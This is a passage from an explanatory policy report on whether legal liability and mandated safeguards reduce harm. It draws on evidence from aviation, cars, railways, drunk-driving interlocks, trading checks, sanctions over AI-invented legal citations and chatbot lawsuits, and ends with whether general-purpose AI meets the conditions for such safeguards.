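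Slabe rejects strict criminal liability, because convicting a company that could prove it had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is meant to express. The Supreme Court has also largely confined such liability to regulatory offences with modest penalties. He would still accept it for a missed reporting deadline or a model released without a required audit.

If the offence covered internal use, it would apply to tests like OpenAI's, but the harm threshold might still exclude them. The intrusion at Hugging Face was alarming mainly because of what it suggested about future incidents, and a statute limited to harm already done could miss it. Legislators could lower the threshold, but this would expose companies to prosecution over minor failures. Legislators would also have to give courts some guidance on what precautions are reasonable. Slabe expects few convictions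 and sees the purpose of the offence as changing how companies behave.

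## Does the threat of liability lead makers to build safer products?

Damages, like Slabe's proposed offence, are supposed to change how companies behave, but it is hard to measure whether they do. Makers who have to pay for accidents have more reason to build safe products, but customers who expect compensation have less reason to use them carefully, and accident counts reflect both effects. Legislators also tend to change liability law when other things, such as insurance prices, are already changing, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the law.

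### Small aircraft

By the early 1990s, lawsuits had helped drive the main American makers of small aircraft out of the business. Planes last for decades, so a company could face a claim over one it had built in the 1930s. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which ended makers' liability for aircraft that had fewer than 20 seats and were at least 18 years old. The exemption immediately covered about two-thirds of the fleet.

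Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the age limit to separate customers' behaviour from makers'. A company can't redesign a plane it sold 18 years ago, so a sudden change in accidents at that age should come from owners and pilots. In a sample of 20,000 planes, they compared those over and under 18 years old, before and after the law, allowing for model, year built and the gradual effects of ageing.

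The yearly chance of an accident fell by about 11%, from 7.4 to 6.6 per thousand planes. The fall was almost the same among planes that turned 18 after the law had passed. When Helland and Tabarrok repeated the analysis as if Congress had acted in 1987, the fall disappeared, which suggests that planes don't become safer at 18 for some other reason. A narrower comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes gave a fall of 15%, but that could have been due to chance. Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) reports a fall of 13.6% in the published version of the study.

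Owners and pilots changed their behaviour once they could no longer sue the planes' makers. The share of planes in active use dropped by about 5%, and night flying, already a small part of the total, fell by two-thirds. To measure precautions, Helland and Tabarrok looked at accidents that investigators had blamed on weather alone, reasoning that these happen to careful and careless pilots alike. In these accidents, pilots of exempt planes were more likely to have worn seat belts, filed a flight plan and had the plane inspected within the past year.

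The effect on deaths is less certain. The working paper converts the 11% into about 58 fewer deaths a year, but its breakdown shows a fall only in minor accidents. In the published version, serious accidents without mechanical failure declined too.

This evidence doesn't show whether liability makes manufacturers more careful, because the method holds their work fixed and they remained liable for each new plane for 18 years. Helland and Tabarrok also caution that aviation is heavily regulated and its customers have plenty of safety information, so customers in other industries may respond differently.

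Liability can also make a product more dangerous by making it expensive. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that small-plane makers' liability costs rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, and attribute a 90% fall in sales of new planes to this rise. Pilots kept flying old planes, which raised the accident rate by an estimated 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Some built their own from kits or plans, and homebuilt planes crash more often. The estimate depends on how much of the fall in sales liability caused, since there was also a recession and high interest rates in the early 1980s.

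### Limits on damages and accidental deaths

Many American states limited what injured people could recover in the 1980s and 1990s. If liability makes companies more careful, accidental deaths should have risen in those states. In *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, Rubin and Shepherd (2007) compared death rates from 1981 to 2000 in states with and without eight kinds of limit. They left out road deaths and controlled for income, age, alcohol consumption and several other factors. Overall, they associate the limits with about 24,000 fewer deaths.

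They suggest that lower liability costs made medicines, safety equipment and doctors cheaper or easier to find, and that potential victims may have taken more care. They can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

The total also depends on an assumption about trends. The main estimate allows for differences in death rates between states and for nationwide changes from year to year, but not for one state's rate already falling faster than another's before the legislature acted. Rubin and Shepherd also ran a version that allows for these different trends. The table compares the two, with percentages calculated from their published estimates.

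| Limit on liability | Change in deaths, main estimate | Change allowing for each state's trend |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on damages for pain and suffering | −3.5% | −2.2% |
| Cap on punitive damages | −0.5% | −0.4% |
| Stricter proof for punitive damages | −2.6% | +0.9% |
| Limits on product liability | −3.8% | +0.1% |
| Limits on interest owed before judgment | −4.9% | −1.7% |
| Victim's insurance payout deducted from damages | +4.7% | +3.6% |
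| Jury may hear about the victim's insurance payout | +2.4% | −1.2% |
| Defendants pay only their own share | +2.1% | −1.4% |

The apparent benefit of limiting product liability disappears once the comparison allows for trends. In the last column, only the effects of caps on pain and suffering and of the rule that deducts insurance payouts are distinguishable from zero, the first only barely. The deduction rule, which can leave an injurer paying nothing, was associated with more deaths in both versions of the comparison, as deterrence theory would predict.

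Public Citizen's *New Report Claiming Connection Between Cutting Legal Rights and Accidental Deaths* (2005) criticized an earlier draft, which had estimated a total of 14,222 fewer deaths. Public Citizen campaigns against limits on lawsuits, but some of its objections are reasonable. Many accidental deaths involve no product or service that anyone could sue over, the causes of death shifted greatly over the period, and in 1999 officials changed how they classified deaths.

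*Tort Reform and Motor Vehicle Deaths* (Rubin and Shepherd, 2006), however, associates the same kinds of reform with about 7,500 more deaths on the roads. Stricter proof for punitive damages was associated with more motor vehicle deaths but fewer deaths elsewhere, and it isn't obvious why the same rule would have opposite effects.

Researchers also disagree about joint and several liability, the rule in the last row of the table. Traditionally, it let a victim collect the whole award from any one of several defendants, however small that defendant's part in the accident. Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2012), in *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, found that accidental deaths fell when states changed the rule, and they think potential injurers took more care. After the change, a careless company could no longer count on a richer one to pay its share. If they are right,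 deterrence improved because the reform moved liability to the people who could prevent the harm, even though victims could expect to recover less.

### Medical devices

Patents can show what makers are working on, whereas accident counts reflect everyone's precautions. According to a Cato Institute brief (2024), there is surprisingly little evidence that liability discourages innovation, and two earlier studies found more research, development and patenting where liability risk was higher.

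One of those studies compared states before and after they limited doctors' liability for malpractice. Patenting of medical devices fell, perhaps because doctors who feared lawsuits less had less use for devices that prevent mistakes. The same researchers, Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, later found the opposite effect among companies that supplied plastics for implants. A plastics supplier can't redesign an implant, so its easiest precaution is to leave the market. When the suppliers' liability risk rose, they restricted sales, and innovation in implants fell sharply.

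Unlike those two studies, *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) measured safety inventions directly, using patents on scanners and other diagnostic devices that use radiation. In October 2009 a Los Angeles medical centre disclosed that wrong scanner settings had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal radiation dose during brain scans. Other overdoses came to light, and the press covered them heavily. Patents on controlling radiation and detecting faults then more than doubled relative to other patents on the same kinds of device.

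Some of the new features were simple, such as alerts when a dose was too high. Others required a different way of building the image, which was slower and produced a less sharp picture but needed far less radiation. Companies that had no part in the accidents responded too.

The liability rules had not changed, so this response is not a measured effect of liability. Galasso and Luo attribute it to customers' greater awareness of the danger. Hospitals ordered fewer high-radiation scans but replaced their scanners sooner. Galasso and Luo's *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies* also cites surveys in which doctors tended to underestimate radiation doses before the accidents and were much more aware of them afterwards. Fear of lawsuits may still have contributed, because a hospital that overdoses a patient can expect a claim, but the study can't separate that fear from concern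 for patients.

Lawsuits against medical device companies seem to slow product launches. Luo and Galasso found that companies that were sued, and others selling the same type of device, introduced fewer new products, although their patenting did not slow. Whether patients were safer depends on which products the companies held back.

### Where markets and regulators already press for safety

A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell question product liability itself because it lacks clear safety gains. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), they argue that a company selling a widely used product already has two reasons to make it safe. Customers who learn of a danger buy something else, and regulators set minimum standards. Liability adds only the safety that these pressures don't produce. They looked at studies of small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine and found little sign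 that liability had made these products safer.

Polinsky and Shavell weigh this small benefit against a large cost. On average, getting a dollar to a victim through the courts takes more than a dollar in legal expenses, which customers pay through higher prices. Victims often have insurance that already covers some of their losses. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that product liability is often not worth having where market pressure and regulation are strong, but they don't extend this to every product.

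John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010) that a few studies of three products can't support such a broad conclusion, and that failing to detect a deterrent effect doesn't show there is none. They also rejected the idea that liability must be justified by safety and compensation alone. In their view, it gives people a way to hold a company to account for wrongfully injuring them, which neither a regulator nor an insurance policy provides.

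The objection about evidence is persuasive because estimates of tort reform's effects change so easily with the method. But Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning is a useful test of where liability is likely to matter. Market pressure depends on customers knowing about a danger and bearing it themselves. The woman the delivery robot hit had not bought a robot, and the grocery company's customers may care more about cheap delivery than about her wrist injury. Liability matters more in such cases when there is also little regulation, as there has been for most AI products.

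### Lawyers who file invented citations

Court sanctions against lawyers offer something close to a natural experiment in punishing the users of AI systems. Language models sometimes produce "hallucinations", plausible but false statements, including citations to cases that don't exist. Lawyers who copy these into court papers without checking them can face fines, suspension or worse.

The first well-known penalty came in June 2023, when a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented and standing by them when challenged. In *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison recalls that he expected the story to "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake.

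The threat of liability did not lead makers to build safer products. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions around the world in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, along with a few where AI use was only alleged. It held 116 cases in late May 2025, 1,455 on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October 2026. Between the last two dates, it grew by about five cases a day.

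Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 of these cases in the United States, of which 885 concerned people representing themselves and 587 concerned lawyers. Cases concerning lawyers rose from four in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, with 361 more in 2026 by early October.

Penalties vary widely. Individual fines ranged from $250 to $7,500 in the federal cases collected in *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026). Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the American lawyers' cases, with a median of $3,000 and a high of $110,204 in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. These figures can include the other side's legal fees as well as fines. Courts had also imposed a professional sanction in 116 cases. According to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, one New York judge ended a case as a sanction and then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000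 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations.

Under Becker's formula, a typical fine appears too small to deter on its own. Suppose that checking a brief's citations takes two hours that a lawyer could otherwise bill at $300 an hour, and that one unchecked brief in fifty leads to a fine. At the median fine, the expected penalty is $60, while skipping the check saves $600. The fine would have to exceed $30,000 to make checking worthwhile. Suspension, lost clients and embarrassment can be much worse than the fine, but a lawyer who believes the software is reliable will think those unlikely too.

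Some judges have reached a similar conclusion. Farashahi (2025) describes a July 2025 ruling in which Judge Anna Manasco said that the misuse of AI called for more than "reprimands and modest fines" and that a penalty should be large enough to make the misuse unprofitable. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* (2026) puts penalties in the first quarter of 2026 at $145,000 and reports that Oregon's Court of Appeals now sets penalties per infraction. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that in Illinois, a firm and one of its partners had to pay a combined $59,500 to the opposing firm that found the fake citations.

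Courts also reduce penalties for lawyers who own up. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined one lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. This leniency gives lawyers a strong reason to confess once caught, but it also means that anyone who plans to apologise can expect a smaller penalty for skipping the check.

Rodriguez argues that sanctions under Rule 11, the federal rule requiring lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before they file, have failed to deter invented citations. He partly blames the rule itself. When an opponent complains, the lawyer has 21 days to withdraw the paper without sanction, and when courts act on their own initiative, some won't punish without proof of bad faith. Rodriguez would remove the 21-day grace period for invented citations, judge every lawyer by whether their conduct was reasonable, and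 make it easier for the other side to recover its costs.

### Why the rising count does not settle the matter

The number of recorded cases depends on how many court papers lawyers write with AI, how often they fail to check those papers, and how often somebody notices. Sanctions are supposed to make lawyers fail to check less often, but that failure rate can't be determined from the database. The count could rise even while sanctions were working if, for example, lawyers used AI to write many more papers.

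| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Briefs written with AI | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Share containing an unchecked, invented citation | 2% | 0.5% |
| Briefs with an invented citation | 200 | 500 |
| Share that somebody notices | 25% | 50% |
| Recorded cases | 50 | 250 |

In this example, cases rise fivefold even though lawyers have become four times as careful. In reality, lawyers' use of AI and the share of invented citations that get caught have probably both risen. In a 2025 survey that Rodriguez cites, 54% of lawyers at private firms said they used generative AI at work for at least one purpose. Judges now know what invented citations look like, opposing lawyers can ask to be paid for finding them, and Charlotin has built software that checks references automatically.

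The count of invented citations might also have been much higher without sanctions. A better test would compare courts that raised their penalties at different times and measure how often invented citations appear in a random sample of filings, including those nobody challenged.

Repeat offences are more direct evidence, because the person has already paid. Bloomberg Government's *New Jersey Lawyer Fined $5,000 for Second Misuse of AI* reports that a lawyer who had been fined $2,500 for fake citations was fined $5,000 for doing it again. He had asked for a $950 fine, noting that he had already paid more than $73,500 in sanctions. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a lawyer who kept making the same kind of error after the other side had exposed it. Above the Law's *Am Law 100 Firm Accused Of Filing Brief Riddled With AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports a new accusation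 against Gordon Rees, a large firm that had already spent more than $50,000 correcting an earlier episode.

These cases show that some lawyers reoffend after being sanctioned, but measuring how often would require following every sanctioned lawyer. A handful of known repeaters among several hundred lawyers would be consistent with sanctions deterring most of those who receive them but few of those who only read about them. In a large firm, the second brief may come from someone who had nothing to do with the first.

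Some courts have tried rules that apply before filing. Rodriguez cites the law professor Raymond Brescia, who expects sanctions to deter somewhat but favours adding ex ante measures, such as orders requiring lawyers to disclose their use of AI. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring a certificate about AI use and decided against it. The Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, imposed a two-year certificate requirement on a firm it had sanctioned. But a certificate still depends on the lawyer checking the citations, whereas software in the court clerk's office could reject any citation missing from a legal database, whether or not the lawyer had checked it.

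### Chatbots after the lawsuits

Punishing lawyers does little to change the software they use. Lawsuits against chatbot companies target the product, and several changes came soon after them.

| Date | Lawsuit or official action | Company announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character.AI over her son's suicide | Character.AI announces new protections for minors on the same day |
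| 9 December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Three days later, it describes a separate model for teenagers and promises parental controls |
| 26 August 2025 | Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI over his suicide | OpenAI says on the same day that parental controls are coming, and launches them on 29 September |
| 11 September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission orders seven companies to explain how they protect children | |
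| 13 October 2025 | California's governor signs a law on companion chatbots | |
| 29 October 2025 | | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November |

A company can't design and build a safety feature on the day a lawsuit arrives, so the order of events only suggests that the lawsuits led to the protections. Character.AI had added a pop-up directing users to a suicide helpline before it announced the other protections, and OpenAI had introduced reminders to take a break three weeks before the Raines sued. The companies may have been preparing for lawsuits they could see coming, responding to the deaths themselves, or bringing forward the announcement of work already under way.

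Character.AI's decision to end teenagers' open-ended chats is harder to explain as routine product development, because it removed something young customers wanted. The timing fits deterrence, since the decision came a year after Garcia sued and five months after a federal judge refused to dismiss most of her case. But it also came less than three weeks after California's new law, and the company's announcement cited news reports and questions from regulators. A company being sued, though, has good reason not to name the lawsuit as the cause, since claimants could treat the statement as an admission.

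Companies that weren't sued in these cases provide a rough comparison. Meta was not a defendant in any of the three lawsuits in the table, but on 17 October 2025 it announced controls that would let parents block their teenagers' chats with its AI characters. However, it had received one of the Federal Trade Commission's orders and faced bad publicity of its own over chatbots and children. As with the radiation scanners, public alarm and fear of being sued next would both have pushed companies toward safer products.

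It is unclear whether the changes made users safer. OpenAI reported on 27 October 2025 that an update had cut unsatisfactory replies in sensitive mental health conversations by between 65% and 80%. That is a large change in the product, but OpenAI set the standard and graded the replies itself, and the figure doesn't measure how the replies affected users.

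## How do approval and mandatory safeguards work, and do they reduce harm?

Aviation has the most developed form of type certification. Before aircraft makers can sell a new design, they have to prove to a government agency that it meets rules they did not write, whereas OpenAI graded its own chatbot's replies. The agency can also ground every aircraft of that type afterwards.

### Certifying an airliner

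A company that wants to sell a new airliner in the United States applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a type certificate. The company and the FAA first settle the certification basis, the list of regulations the design has to meet. It normally consists of the airliner rules in force on the application date, plus special conditions the FAA writes for features those rules do not cover.

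The company's engineers then look for hazards, using the method in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024). They start with the aircraft's functions, such as slowing down on the runway, before anyone has decided how the aircraft will perform them. For each function, they ask what would happen if it failed or operated at the wrong moment. They grade each outcome by severity, and the grade determines how often the failure is allowed to occur.

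| Severity | Typical effect | Highest permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, a little more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the crew | 1 in 10 million |
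| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* sets out the rough arithmetic behind the figure of one in a billion. In the 1970s there were about four accidents per million flight hours worldwide. Attributing a tenth of them to aircraft systems gives four per ten million hours, and regulators aimed for fewer than one in the same number of hours. They then assumed that a large aircraft has about a hundred failure conditions that could cause such an accident, and divided the target equally among them, which gives one per billion hours for each.

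Suppose a company sells 1,000 aircraft and each flies for 60,000 hours. A catastrophic failure condition exactly at the limit would have about a 6% chance of ever occurring in the fleet. With a hundred such conditions, the fleet would have about six accidents on average.

No company could prove a rate this low by flying. Being 95% confident of it would require about three billion flight hours without the failure, which would take 1,000 aircraft more than 300 years of non-stop flying. Engineers therefore calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts. Suppose a backup valve can break unnoticed. If inspections ensure that it is broken no more than a thousandth of the time, and the main valve fails once in a million hours, both will be broken at the same time about once in a billion hours.

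The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. A burst tyre could cut the pipes to both valves, for example, so engineers also have to look for single events that could cause both failures. With very narrow exceptions, the rules also prohibit designs in which any single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely the engineers think it is. The FAA doesn't usually accept a calculation alone as proof, because the inputs are too uncertain.

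Software needs a different approach because it doesn't wear out. A mistake in the code produces the same wrong result whenever the same conditions arise, and a complex system has too many possible states for anyone to test them all. The FAA therefore accepts development assurance, which doesn't assign the software a failure probability but judges it largely by how carefully the company specified, wrote and checked it. The process is stricter when a failure could have more severe effects. Under DO-178, an industry standard that the FAA recognises, engineers working on the most critical software have to link every requirement to the code that carries it out and to a test, and have other people check much of their work.

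The company backs up its analysis with tests on the ground, in simulators and in the air. If the FAA is satisfied, it issues the type certificate. It also approves the factory's production system, and each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate.

The FAA's control continues after the sale. The safety calculations depend on mechanics finding hidden faults in time, so the inspections for those faults become compulsory. Companies have to report serious failures in service, and the FAA can order owners to fix a fault before they fly again.

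### What makes the calculation possible

The one-in-a-billion figure depends on knowing how the parts fail. Valves stick, pipes leak and metal cracks in ways familiar to engineers, and manufacturers can estimate how often from service records. The company also builds every aircraft to the same approved drawings and needs approval to change them, so a failure rate measured on one aircraft is good evidence about the next.

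Where these conditions are missing, the FAA doesn't ask for a probability. It considers it infeasible to quantify errors by pilots or mechanics, so specialists judge whether a crew would notice a warning and respond in time. For the Boeing 737 MAX, the assumption that crews would do so turned out to be badly wrong. The FAA also exempts emergency lighting and some escape equipment from the probability limits, because evacuations vary too much for anyone to define the scenarios. It requires particular design features or reliability tests for this equipment instead.

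It is hard to say how many lives certification saves. Airliner accidents have become much rarer since the 1970s, but engines, radar and pilot training have improved too, and no regulator has left a comparable group of airliners uncertified. Individual safeguards are easier to evaluate because some vehicles get them years before others.

### Stability control in cars

Electronic stability control helps a driver who is losing control of a car. When sensors detect that the car is starting to spin or slide, a computer brakes individual wheels or reduces engine power, often without the driver noticing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required it on new cars and other light vehicles from September 2011.

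*Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control* (Webb, 2025), written for NHTSA, compared vehicles of the same model built before and after stability control became standard. It used 136 models that went from having no stability control to having it on every vehicle, where possible without other safety changes at the same time. In police-reported crashes from 2013 to 2015, vehicles with stability control had a 47.7% lower risk of a single-vehicle crash that began with a rollover, after allowing for travel speed and type of vehicle. Webb also reports odds 51.6% lower, but the published coefficient implies 48.4%. The vehicles without stability control were older, which may explain a little of the difference.

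NHTSA estimates that stability control saved more than 7,000 lives in the United States between 2011 and 2015. The number saved each year grew from 682 in 2010 to 1,580 in 2014 as new cars replaced old ones, according to IIHS's *Life-saving benefits of ESC continue to accrue* (2016).

These figures measure the effect of stability control, only part of which is due to the mandate. The 682 lives were saved in 2010, before the full requirement took effect, and luxury brands had made stability control standard earlier than others. Because buyers themselves benefit from it, Polinsky and Shavell would expect the market to supply some of the safety. The mandate accounts only for lives saved in cars that would otherwise have lacked stability control, and the NHTSA totals don't count those separately.

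The stability control rule also worked without requiring approval before sale. American carmakers certify their own cars, whereas European law requires type approval. An American carmaker that left out stability control would be breaking the law on every car it sold, and NHTSA could discover this by buying one and testing it.

### Positive train control

In 2008 a commuter train driver who had been texting passed a red signal in Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train. The driver and 24 other people died. A heavier legal penalty probably wouldn't have prevented the crash, since the driver's life already depended on watching the signals.

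Congress responded by requiring positive train control, a system that stops the train when the crew doesn't. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Positive train control system* (2026), a computer on the train continuously calculates the distance needed to stop, using the train's speed and weight and the slope and curve of the track. If the train is about to pass a red signal or take a curve too fast, the computer warns the driver. If the driver doesn't react in time, it applies the brakes, and the crew can't release them until the train has stopped.

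The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had wanted such a system for half a century. When the railways finished installing positive train control, the NTSB (2021) said it would have prevented 154 accidents that the board investigated between 1969 and 2019. Such accidents had killed nearly 300 people and injured about 6,700, board member Jennifer Homendy said in remarks reported by METRO Magazine.

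There is less evidence about accidents since then. In *Rail Safety and Opportunities for Progress*, Rush and Moscoso (2026) credit the system with helping to reduce the most catastrophic accidents. They work for the railways' trade association, and their main figure, a 31% fall in the train accident rate since 2005, covers accidents from all causes and starts 15 years before the railways finished installing the system. The system was meant to prevent about six deaths a year on average, so its effect may take many years to show in the statistics.

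Positive train control doesn't cover every kind of collision. In March 2024 a freight train near Easton, Pennsylvania, ran into the back of a stationary one, and a third train then hit the wreckage. Railways often let one train follow another into the same section of track at restricted speed, which means no more than 20 mph and slow enough to stop within half the distance the driver can see. The driver was doing 13 mph on a bend and saw the other train when it was about eight wagons away. Positive train control could enforce the 20 mph limit, but it had no data on where the stopped train was or how far the driver could see. The NTSB's *Norfolk Southern Railway Multitrain Collision and Derailment* (2025) lists this gap as a contributing factor.

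### Drunk driving: block the car or punish the driver

Stability control and train control protect people who are trying not to crash. Drunk drivers have chosen to take the risk, so lawmakers can try either to deter them or to stop the car. American states have used both approaches on people convicted of the same offence, so their experience offers the closest available comparison between punishment and prevention.

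An alcohol ignition interlock is a breathalyser wired to a car's ignition. The engine won't start if the driver's breath contains more than a set amount of alcohol, and the driver must give further samples during the journey. Offenders typically have to bring the car in every 30 days so a technician can check for tampering.

*Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes* (Elder, Voas and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 15 studies, most of which compared offenders who had interlocks with offenders whose licences were suspended. The table shows how much more or less often the interlock group was re-arrested for drunk driving.

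| Study | While the interlock was fitted | After its removal |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | 64% less | 33% more |
| Nine other studies (median) | 75% less | 7% less |
| New Mexico, first-time offenders | 61% less | 18% less |
| New Mexico, repeat offenders | 65% less | 9% less |

In the randomised trial and the two New Mexico studies, the differences in reoffending after the interlock was removed could easily be due to chance. The interlock prevents most repeat offences while it is in the car but doesn't seem to have a lasting effect on the driver's behaviour.

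Elder and colleagues think little of the effect is due to more careful offenders being likelier to agree to an interlock, because the trial that assigned offenders to the programme at random found a similar reduction. Re-arrests also rose sharply among drivers who had interlocks once the devices were removed.

Suspending a licence can prevent more crashes than requiring an interlock because suspended drivers drive less, although many still drive. In Quebec, first-time offenders with interlocks had 3.6 times the overall crash risk of those with suspended licences, and repeat offenders had 2.2 times the risk. Neither group with interlocks had a higher rate of single-vehicle crashes at night, which researchers use as a proxy for drunk driving. The interlocks let offenders drive legally again, which exposed them to the ordinary risks of driving sober. In California, drivers with interlocks crashed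 about as often as the general public.

The bigger weakness is that most offenders never get an interlock. According to *Ignition Interlock Devices for all DUI Offenders*, a 2025 paper from Responsibility.org, only 15% of people arrested for drunk driving and 42% of those convicted install one. Some say they have no car, and others wait out the suspension. If an interlock cuts repeat offences by 75%, installing one for 42% of convicted drivers cuts repeat offences across the whole group by about 32%.

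Judges can get more offenders to install an ignition interlock by making the alternative worse. When one programme offered offenders a choice between an interlock and electronically monitored home arrest, about two-thirds chose the interlock. The device works on people whom threats have failed to deter, but courts may still need to threaten them with something worse to get it installed.

Laws that require interlocks for everyone convicted of drunk driving seem to have a larger effect than the devices alone would explain. *State alcohol ignition interlock laws and fatal crashes* associates these laws with 26% fewer drunk drivers in fatal crashes, compared with no interlock law. Elder and colleagues cite estimates that at most 40% of drinking drivers killed in crashes had an earlier offence. If 42% of those drivers had interlocks, and the interlocks stopped three-quarters of their drunk driving,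 the number of drunk drivers in fatal crashes would fall by about 13%. The rest of the reduction may come from drivers who stay sober because they don't want an interlock, which would be deterrence, or from other changes in the states that passed these laws.

California's results are harder to interpret. The California State Transportation Agency found that alcohol-related crashes, injuries and deaths rose after the state expanded its interlock programme, but fatality rates rose similarly in the rest of the country. MADD (2026), a campaign group against drunk driving, reports that interlocks blocked more than 335,000 attempts to drive drunk in 2025. That shows how often the devices intervene but not how many crashes they prevent, because one driver can make several attempts and most drunk journeys don't end in a crash.

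### Checks on automated trading

In each of these cases a person was still driving, but in share trading, software often decides what to buy and sends the order faster than anyone could check it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the Market Access Rule in 2010 partly because some brokers were letting customers send orders straight to exchanges without the brokers checking them first.

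The rule applies to brokers that have direct access to a market. Before an order leaves for the exchange, the broker's systems must block it if:

- it would take the customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit
- its price or size is outside reasonable limits, or it appears to be a duplicate
- it breaks a regulation that applies before an order is placed, or the customer may not trade that share.

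Only authorised people may use the trading system, and the broker's surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades. The broker must control the checks itself, review them every year and have its chief executive certify that they comply. None of these requirements depends on the broker understanding why the trading software tries to place an order.

The rule had been in force for about a year when Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost control of its software. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the company, Knight was installing new code on eight servers in late July 2012, and a technician missed one. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted.

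When the market opened on 1 August, the switch activated Power Peg on the eighth server. The old function was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that kept count and had not retested the function, so it kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, while handling 212 small customer orders, it made more than four million trades in 154 stocks. By then Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't have. It lost more than $460 million getting rid of these positions, needed emergency funding within days, and merged with a competitor the following year.

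Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading had gone wrong, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

The kind of check the rule required would have stopped most of this. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but it had not connected the limit to any system that could block orders. At their average rate of growth, the positions would have passed $2 million in under a second. Knight relied on people watching a screen that didn't alert them when the company exceeded its limits.

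The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the Market Access Rule. The fine can hardly have mattered to Knight compared with its $460 million loss, and a larger one would probably not have prevented the failure. Knight already had every financial reason to install the checks. Its managers seem to have misjudged the risk rather than decided it was worth taking, and a penalty does little about a risk that nobody has noticed. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when it accidentally used test data in live trading, and it fixed that problem without looking for others like it.

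The rule failed at Knight for much the same reason. It specified what the company had to build, but nobody outside the company had to see the checks working before trading continued. An exchange could have made the rule a gated one by requiring every broker to send a deliberately oversized order through a test system and show that the broker's own software blocked it.

### What mandates cost

Even a mandate that everybody follows can be a poor use of money. Before positive train control became compulsory, the Federal Railroad Administration had repeatedly said that direct safety benefits could not justify requiring it immediately. The agency's 20-year estimates for the final rule, reported in the GAO's *Department of Transportation, Federal Railroad Administration* (2010), put the costs at $9.5 billion to $13.2 billion, depending on the discount rate, and the benefits at $440 million to $674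 million, so the estimated costs were about twenty times the benefits. The railways eventually spent roughly $15 billion on the system, according to the Insurance Journal (2024).

Congress acted after several widely reported accidents, which drew attention to the danger but did not lower the cost of the safeguard. The same money might have saved more lives at level crossings. Rush and Moscoso cite a North Carolina scheme in which better gates and barriers cut drivers' violations by as much as 98%.

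Mandates can also take a long time to have any effect. Congress first gave the railways until the end of 2015 to install positive train control. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* records that Congress later moved the deadline to 2018 and allowed extensions to the end of 2020, and that the railways met this final deadline. In December 2017 a passenger train in DuPont, Washington, took a 30 mph curve at 78 mph and derailed, killing three people. The NTSB concluded that positive train control would have prevented the accident, but the system wasn't yet working on that line. Stability control spread more smoothly, but the rule applied only to new cars, so people in older cars didn't benefit from it.

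Rules can also make a design hard to change. Rush and Moscoso complain that track inspection rules written for people on foot are slowing the use of automated inspection. The problem is real, although railways have a financial interest in replacing those inspectors. Ignition interlocks show the danger of requiring a technology too early. Some of the first prototypes tested a driver's reactions and gave many false alarms, and the first breath-testing model, in 1970, was unreliable in some conditions. Requiring either design would have locked many sober drivers out of their cars.

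Regulators can avoid part of this problem by setting the required result and leaving the method open. The FAA limits how often a catastrophic failure may occur and lets manufacturers propose how to prove they meet the limit. But this requires a result that the FAA can measure or calculate. Where it can't, as with evacuation equipment, it requires particular features instead.

### Does general-purpose AI meet the conditions?

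The safeguards that worked best all respond to something that engineers can define and detect before the harm occurs, such as a skid, a red signal or alcohol on the breath. They also have a safe response available, such as stopping a train or preventing a car from starting. An airliner can't stop in mid-air, so its designers rely heavily on backups.

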